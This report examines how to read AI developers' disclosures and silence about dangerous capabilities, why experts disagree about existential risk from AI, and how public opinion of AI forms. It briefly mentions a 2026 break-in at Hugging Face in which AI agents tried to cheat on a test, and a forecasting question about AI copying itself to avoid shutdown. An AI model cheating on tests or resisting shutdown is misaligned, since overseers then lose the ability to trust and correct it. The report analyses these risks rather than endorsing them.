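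Disclosure can hurt a frontier developer in several ways. Rivals can copy a method it describes, and copyright owners can use details of its training data in court. Jiang (2025) explains in *Module 4* that competition makes silence more common, because the more a disclosure would help rivals, the better the news has to be for a company to share it. Competition in AI is intense, so a developer's refusal to reveal its training compute is probably very weak evidence about danger.

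The calculation assumes that disclosure has the same downside for every developer, which Smith notes is a common criticism of this kind of model. The downside probably grows with the danger of the capability, since the most alarming results are often the riskiest to publish. A developer that stays silent may therefore be withholding its most serious findings as well as modest ones.

Smith also points out that companies as a group would be better off if they could commit never to disclose. Disclosure changes which companies look good but not the average opinion of them, so as a group they gain nothing for the cost of disclosing. The public may still benefit from the information, for instance by preparing for an attack. So honest companies can disclose less than would be best for society even when none of them has anything shameful to hide.

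### When nobody knows whether evidence exists

The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company's silence can be misleading even if disclosure is free, as long as the audience can't tell whether the company has any evidence. A developer with bad results can then pass for one that has not run the test.

The size of the effect is easy to work out on the same scale from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the probability that the developer has no evidence. Developers with evidence disclose it only if their quality is above some threshold *y*, and outsiders put a silent developer at exactly *y*, their best estimate for a mixture of untested models and bad ones. Solving the condition that Jiang gives for the threshold yields

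y = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

If there is a one in four chance that the developer ran no test, *y*, the threshold below which a developer withholds its results, is one third. Half of the silent developers have no results, and the other half have results in the worst third of the range. Outsiders rate them all at one third, so a developer that knows its model is as bad as possible gets the same rating as one that ran no test. If the chance of no test falls to one in 100, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and nearly every developer with results publishes them.

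Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro closely matches Dye's case because, according to Transformer, outsiders did not know for weeks whether Google had done any safety tests on it. Inconclusive tests have the same effect as missing ones. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear answer stays silent about low quality so that buyers will suspect the tests were inconclusive. Tests of frontier models often give no clear answer, so this explanation for a developer's silence is nearly always plausible.

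Smith suggests that cost is the more likely reason for silence when a company obviously has the information, and that Dye's explanation fits better when outsiders can't tell whether it does. A developer certainly knows how much compute it used. Outsiders can be much less sure that it has measured how much a new model helps a novice in a laboratory, since such a trial takes months.

Some companies may prefer not to look for problems. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality because buyers would then demand to see it. This resembles the first practice that Ezell and Bucknall describe. The theory suggests that outsiders would learn something from a list of the tests a developer had run, even without the results, because the developer could no longer hide a bad result by implying that it had never run the test.

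A developer may also be unsure whether its readers will see a result as good news. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, consider a company that does not know what its audience wants to hear. Proof that a model is very good at hacking could attract investors and alarm regulators. A developer that expects both to read its report may leave out the result, whatever it was.

People tend not to treat silence as bad news, even when it is. Jin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 324 participants. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. By the logic of unravelling, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

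Senders whose number was 4 or 5 revealed it about 95% of the time, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Silence worked in their favor, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. In the version where participants learned the true number after every round, they eventually behaved as the theory predicts. General statistics about how often senders disclosed each number did not produce the same change.

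Legislators and investors have more at stake than the students in the experiment, who guessed numbers for small sums, and they can hire advisers. But the experiment's main lesson about feedback probably applies even more strongly to AI. A person who trusts a developer's silence about a dangerous capability may never learn whether that trust was justified, or may learn only after a disaster.

### Claims that outsiders cannot verify

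All of this assumes that a company can keep quiet but can't lie. That assumption fails for many of the statements that matter most. When a developer says that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, outsiders can't check the claim, at least at first. Economists call an unverifiable statement that costs nothing to make "cheap talk".

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that an informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will reveal only a rough range for the truth. A worked example in *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows why. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The public wants precautions that match the true danger, but the developer always wants precautions that are higher by an amount *b*, perhaps because strict rules would hold back its smaller rivals.

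If the developer named an exact figure and the public believed it, the developer would add *b* every time. The public would learn to discount the figure, and the developer would then add more. What can survive is a choice between two vague messages, "low" and "high", with the boundary at

½ − 2b

With *b* at 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. The public responds to "low" with precautions of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true danger is 0.3, the developer would like precautions of 0.4. Both responses are 0.25 away from that, so it has no reason to lie. A developer that wanted people to underestimate the danger would face the same problem in reverse. Once *b* reaches a quarter of the scale, no message is credible, and the public does best to ignore what the developer says.

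A precise figure in a warning that outsiders can't verify deserves less trust than the warning's general claim. For example, "our model is very good at hacking" can be informative even if "our model has found thousands of critical flaws" is not. If a developer would want to cause alarm whether or not the danger was real, its warnings are no evidence of danger, however sincere they sound.

Few real statements are free of consequences for the speaker, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a range, with most communication somewhere between them. A developer caught giving a false warning may lose the trust of customers and governments, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Acting on a warning can also cost the developer money. Anthropic gave up revenue when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale,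 which made its warning more credible than a blog post alone would have been. The signal would be weaker if Anthropic had another reason to wait, such as too few chips to serve more customers.

Listeners can also learn more by comparing speakers with different interests. When Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain from the same answer, their agreement on it is only modest evidence. Confirmation from people who would have preferred the opposite answer, such as HAWK's designers, is much stronger evidence.

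### Working out how far to change one's mind

Probability theory gives a way to combine these considerations. A reader starts with some estimate of how likely a danger is, called the prior, and then asks how much more probable the developer's behaviour is if the danger is real than if it is not. This second number is the likelihood ratio. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

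Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model can do a specific dangerous thing. The developer then warns that it can. Assume the developer would give this warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.3 if it were not, because the developer likes the attention or is easily alarmed. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

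In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims of this kind, 100 are true. The developer warns about 90 of the true claims and 270 of the 900 false ones, so a quarter of its 360 warnings are correct. A warning therefore raises the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 25%. That is reason to take the warning seriously, although the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

Now suppose that a false warning would seriously harm the developer, so it warns only 5% of the time when there is no danger. The ratio rises to 18 and the probability of danger to 67%, even though the wording of the warning may be exactly the same.

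Readers can weigh silence in the same way. The first developer stays silent with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it is not. Its silence lowers the probability that the danger is real from 10% to under 2%, which is very reassuring. But if the developer often conceals real dangers, staying silent about them with probability 0.6, its silence lowers the probability only to about 9%, and the reader learns almost nothing from it.

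The same concealment also changes what a warning means. A developer that stays silent about 60% of real dangers warns about only 40% of them. The table shows the results for four kinds of developer, all starting from 10%.

| Developer | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with many false alarms | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
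| Open, with few false alarms | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Secretive, with many false alarms | 40% | 30% | 13% | 8.7% |
| Secretive, with few false alarms | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |

Someone who believes that developers both hype and hide dangers should therefore hardly react to anything they say, but should not feel reassured either. Whether a developer warns or stays silent, the probability stays close to where it began, and only other evidence can improve the estimate. Even a warning from the least reliable developer in the table raises the probability slightly, so the table doesn't support the step critics sometimes take from "the companies are hyping this" to "there is no danger".

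The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any developer. Several kinds of fact would help to pin them down.

The prior should come from evidence that does not depend on the developer, such as government tests of similar models or the abilities of open-weight ones. With a prior of 1%, the warning in the example would raise the probability to only about 15%, instead of 67%.

A reader can check a developer's old warnings to estimate how often it warns falsely, though the answer depends on the type of claim. Anthropic's record on software flaws, for example, gives a reader reason to put more weight on its next claim to have found a flaw than on its next claim about how severe the flaw is. What the company risks by being wrong also matters, including whether it has set a date by which outsiders will be able to check.

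How often developers conceal dangers is harder to estimate. One could list the dangers revealed by leaks, accidents or outside testers and count how many the developer had already disclosed. But the list would omit every danger that is still secret, so it would make companies look more open than they are. When a developer says nothing about a danger, the most useful fact is whether it ran the relevant test and was free to publish the result. If it ran no test, its silence is no evidence about what the test would have found.

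Finally, a reader can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Independent warnings from two companies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 10% probability to 50%. If the second company is only repeating what it heard from the first, the probability should rise only to 25%.

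## Why experts disagree about the risk

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists at the extremes, Yann LeCun at under 1% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99%. Secrecy could explain part of this disagreement, since people who have seen different evidence may well reach different conclusions. But people with similar access disagree too. The insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI whom Mills described were divided over whether the companies could fix the problems with their unreleased models.

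### Company staff and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about whether AI will take over the work of AI research. If it does, each generation of models might build a better one faster than the last, a process called an intelligence explosion. The team invited 182 people, found through papers on the subject, conference workshops, professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Of the 25 who took part, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Field sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified each person's position on the main questions.

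Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how close it was. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting models to produce original ideas or to tell good ideas from bad ones. The company researchers all said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics often said they had given it little thought.

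One explanation is that company staff see more of how the models develop. A former company researcher told the interviewers that people inside had watched the models improve for years and had seen earlier objections proved wrong. An academic who reads about each model after its release has not had that experience.

The other explanation is that the companies attract and reward people who already believe. Participants from the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. Sceptics added that the companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. But universities reward certain beliefs too. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that anyone who mentions an intelligence explosion there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

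Former employees' views can help us compare the explanations, because these people have seen inside the company but no longer depend on it for a salary. If access is what convinces people, former staff should mostly agree with current staff. Field and colleagues found that former employees had mixed views on the path to automated research. This is slight evidence against the idea that access is what convinces people, but there were only four former employees, and people may leave a company because they doubt its plans. A better test would record researchers' views before they join and again a year later. The first answers would show the effect of selection, and any change after a year would show the effect of working there.

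In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on model training there and at OpenAI. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Coxon gave up a job to say this, which is good evidence that the fear is sincere. But sincerity doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, because a company that attracts believers would also have sincere employees.

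### What surveys of researchers can show

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

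About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey did so. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific association for AI, read the questions and declined. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". AI Impacts ran the survey, and its *FAQ* replies that the survey asked about apocalyptic outcomes in four different ways and got similar medians, generally 5% but 10% for one wording. This is a good answer to the complaint that one badly worded question produced the result, but it doesn't show what the people who declined would have said.

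Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. Before a 2026 event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the same question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. They attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to the changes in the question and two more years of AI progress.

More recent surveys also suggest widespread concern. In the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander used to defend the companies, over half gave at least a 10% chance of a similar outcome. The apparent increase from 5% may reflect the wording, since one version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.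 Someone might hold that policy preference whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

In a 2025 survey, Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about the risk. Of 1,090 people invited, 111 responded, about two thirds of them academics. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

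Many survey respondents did not know the ideas behind some researchers' worries about advanced AI. When asked about "instrumental convergence", the argument that staying switched on and gaining resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among respondents familiar with research on supervising AI more capable than humans, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

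Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. The data support a modest version of this claim. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, since someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field also attended, and they knew somewhat less than other respondents about standard machine learning.

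Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. None changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. A five-minute reading is also a weak test of whether evidence can change an expert's mind.

### When people share their evidence

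The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run much longer tests. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than the other participants, especially about AI, and that four months of argument changed neither group's views much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, particularly on long-term questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme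 forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also found that those people overestimated how worried others were.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a follow-up study in April and May 2023, designed to find exactly where the two sides disagreed. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 worried experts read the same background material and debated online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert 31.

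| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

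The sceptics and the worried experts agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how quickly it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement.

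The odds formula from the previous section shows why experts can share evidence and still disagree this much. Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The sceptics' estimate rises from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the worried experts' from 20% to 71%, so the gap between them grows in percentage points. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not.

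The groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 comes closer to such a demonstration than anything available to them in 2023, though the AI agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test rather than to survive.

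A study by the Forecasting Research Institute is the best evidence that unequal access to information is not the main cause of disagreement about extinction risk from AI. Two groups, one much more worried than the other, shared their evidence and still gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 100. But the institute picked the groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap is larger than among experts in general. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, also helped choose the worried experts. The evidence the groups shared was mostly public, and nobody has run the same experiment with a developer's private test results.

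In other fields, researchers who disagree often shift their views slightly when they work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the surveyed researchers who had worked this way said someone had changed their mind, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How the forecasts have fared

Thirty-eight of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

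| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four misses, so they are not separate failures. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that extended current trends. A forecaster's accuracy was also unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was. The surprise about capabilities is therefore a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it doesn't show that the pessimists are right about extinction.

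Some forecasters have predicted AI progress more accurately over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three quarters of the forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so people worried about AI can judge near-term progress well.

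The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, panellists predicted AI's time horizon at the end of the year, using METR's measure at a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. Access probably mattered here, because Anthropic's staff had already been using the model, and any of them could have made a better forecast than someone who knew only the published trend.

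FRI asked the panel in mid-2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups raised their ratings in response to new public evidence, and the superforecasters, who had expected less, raised theirs more.

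*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on a panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, with Claude in November 2026. Forecasters could dispute whether a proof that a mathematician guided counts as AI's own, but probably few of those who said 30% expected one so soon.

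### Why no one is an expert in the whole question

A machine-learning researcher knows how to train a model and may be able to predict what the next one will do. Judging the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic also requires knowing where attackers fail in the laboratory, what terrorist groups want, and how quickly health services would notice an outbreak. Virologists, intelligence analysts and public-health officials know these things, but few of them can predict what next year's models will do. The 2025 laboratory trial shows the danger of substituting one kind of knowledge for another, since models that did well on written tests were much less help to novices doing laboratory work.

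Suppose the risk is the product of three probabilities: that a model has the ability, that someone uses it to attack, and that the defences fail. An expert who knows the first exactly but could be wrong by a factor of ten on each of the others could be wrong about the risk by a factor of 100. A security expert might have the same problem, knowing the third probability but not the first two.

Even specialists in AI risk usually cover only part of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 people, nearly all with at least two years' work on AI risk. About 60% listed expertise in the difficulty of understanding how models work, 57% in failures of governance and 29% in the concentration of power. The panel had wide knowledge, but only nine members worked at frontier companies (4% of those who described their employer), so it had little direct experience of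 the newest models.

Disciplines also differ in what they accept as evidence. Field uses the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which reasons from faults in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about the limits of very advanced systems. An engineer may dismiss a thought experiment about superhuman AI as speculation, while a philosopher may think that faults in today's systems are weak evidence about superhuman AI. More data on current models would therefore help the engineer more than the philosopher.

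### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone without expertise can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and third-party assessments, interests and biases, and track records.

A layperson usually can't judge experts' technical arguments directly, but can still learn from watching them debate. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who answers none. By this test, a sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence is less credible than one who can explain why it is wrong. But the sceptics in FRI's follow-up could explain the opposing case, and the debate produced no clear winner. The test also fails when a company researcher's best argument rests on results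 that the company won't release.

Agreement seems more promising, since thousands of researchers have given an opinion. Goldman shows that the number of experts can mean very little. When a second expert agrees with the first, the strength of their joint evidence is

joint likelihood ratio = first expert's ratio × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false)

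When one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement strengthens the evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second would agree 80% of the time either way, the agreement adds nothing. If the second would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, the agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. The second expert therefore has to be able to catch the first one's mistakes, by running a separate test or checking the reasoning critically.

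Much of the agreement about AI does not come from independent judgments. Ten employees who have seen the same internal result provide little more evidence than one, unless some of them have checked it. Academics who have absorbed the same culture of scepticism are not judging independently either. AISI's agreement with a developer about a model's hacking skill is stronger evidence, because AISI ran its own tests and could have got a different answer.

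Experts on the two sides have similar credentials. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who think AI could endanger civilisation, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who disagrees. The award recognised their work on neural networks, and no university or professional body certifies expertise in AI risk as a whole.

Experts' interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Checking for interests works best when only one side has something to gain. In the dispute over AI risk, company staff may own shares, safety researchers' jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously, and academics risk their reputations if they sound alarmist. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*,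 asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased, and suspects that this is usually the case. Goldman adds that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which an outsider would find hard to detect.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. People who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. They can also check forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, which gives them good reason to favour people who have made such forecasts accurately. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't help them in this way, because the result would come too late for anyone to use it to choose an expert. In FRI's tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions didn't show whom to believe on the long-term ones. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and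 these may reveal a connection that the first 38 did not.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople should give up trying to pick the right expert, because trying will not reliably give them a better-justified belief. They could instead combine the experts' answers. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median depends on who is asked. The median probability given for roughly the same catastrophe was 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023, about 50% in the audience at Harvard and 0.12% among FRI's sceptics.

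## How the public forms its view of advanced AI

Most people judge AI by the products they have tried, the news, and what companies and campaigners say about it, and never compare experts' forecasts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In the survey, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. The AI summaries above search results were read by 60%, so at least one adult in ten reads them without using a chatbot.

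Pew also asked what technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that about three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. About seven in ten people who didn't use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year, most often because they weren't interested.

### Casual users and technical users

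In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, argued that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different products. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, some people tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, saw it make silly mistakes, and still judge AI by them. Others pay for the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They have watched models reorganise whole programs and find security flaws unaided. Karpathy thought both groups had seen something real but were talking past each other.

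Casual users can easily misjudge how capable advanced AI is from ChatGPT's voice mode. Willison (2026) noted that people naturally expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest one, but identified voice mode as a GPT-4o-era model, much weaker than OpenAI's best. In April 2026, it still gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024.

Karpathy also argued that paying for a better model would not change everyone's mind, because models had improved most in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the results, and a computer can check whether a program works much more easily than whether advice is wise or a letter is well written. Businesses also pay well for programming, so AI companies put more of their staff on it. Someone who asks the best available model for recipes and holiday plans may therefore see little progress.

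Usage figures suggest that few people have seen the best models at work. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and just over 50 million paying subscribers, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), so about one user in 18 paid. In March, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI. About half had used an AI service in the past week. Of those, 37% had ever used AI for technical work such as programming or data analysis, and only 9% had used an agent that completed tasks by itself. That 9% is about one American adult in 20, though the share has probably grown since.

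Many users don't know how good a model they are judging. In the same survey, 18% of AI users said the service switched them to a slower or less capable version at least once or twice a month. Another 25% weren't sure whether this ever happened.

There is also evidence that people who pay for access to more advanced models often don't use them. In 2025, ChatGPT's subscribers could use a menu to choose "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That August, Sam Altman said that only 7% of Plus subscribers had been using one on a given day (quoted in Willison, 2025). The share rose to 24% after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to longer reasoning automatically.

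OpenAI has since estimated, by counting the tokens its models spend on reasoning, that a typical power user uses seven times as much of this ability as a typical user. The Algorithmic Bridge explains that the estimate compares the top 5% of users with the median paying user, so the gap exists even among people who pay. OpenAI sells tokens, so it has an interest in people using more of them. Token counts also measure how much people use a model, which is only loosely related to how well they understand it.

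People on paid plans tend to use AI more for work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that, among employed AI users, 38% of those on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own plan and 76% of those whose employer provided one. Cause and effect could run either way, since people with demanding tasks have more reason to pay. Many workplace plans are Microsoft Copilot, which often comes bundled with office software, so having one doesn't mean that someone has had an agent do a day's programming.

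These figures show what people use, but not what they believe. A direct test of Karpathy's argument would ask the same people which products they use and what they think AI can do. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes something close to this, a monthly survey since October of how a sample of about 2,000 adults use AI and how they feel about it. But someone can feel bad about AI because it works poorly or because it works too well, so questions about feelings can't fully establish what people think it can do.

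The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 gives indirect support. Respondents forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Yet the public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which was close to the experts' forecast. The two groups differed mainly in how long they expected rapid progress to continue. Experts also differ from the public in training, income and much else, so the survey can't show that using better products caused the difference in forecasts.

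### What the polls find

Most of the public is worried about AI, unlike Karpathy's casual users, who laugh at it. In a Pew survey question about the increased use of AI "in daily life", the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). YouGov (2026) instead let people choose as many feelings as they liked from a list.

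| Poll in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June | 3,488 | Increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 5,119 | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| The same | 5,119 | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40% negative, 31% equally good and bad, 16% positive |
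| The same | 5,119 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% little or none |
| YouGov, March–April | 1,099 | Feelings about advances in AI | 54% cautious, 47% concerned, 38% sceptical |

The wording of a question can greatly change how concerned people appear to be. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Within four months, pollsters could report that 47%, 52% or 80% of Americans were concerned. People who are somewhat concerned but more excited count towards the 80% but not the 52%.

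Young adults use AI the most, but 48% of adults under 30 expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to cause the worry. McClain and Park found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Karpathy's argument may explain why people disagree about what AI can do, but it doesn't explain how they feel about it. A young programmer who sees an agent finish a week's work in an hour may well be both impressed and alarmed.

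About six in ten Americans lack confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. Views of the government depend more on party. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Nothing about the technology would push the two parties in opposite directions, so many people were probably responding to who was in charge.

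### Where the public and experts differ

The best comparison comes from McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 they asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, the same questions. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
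|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
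| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

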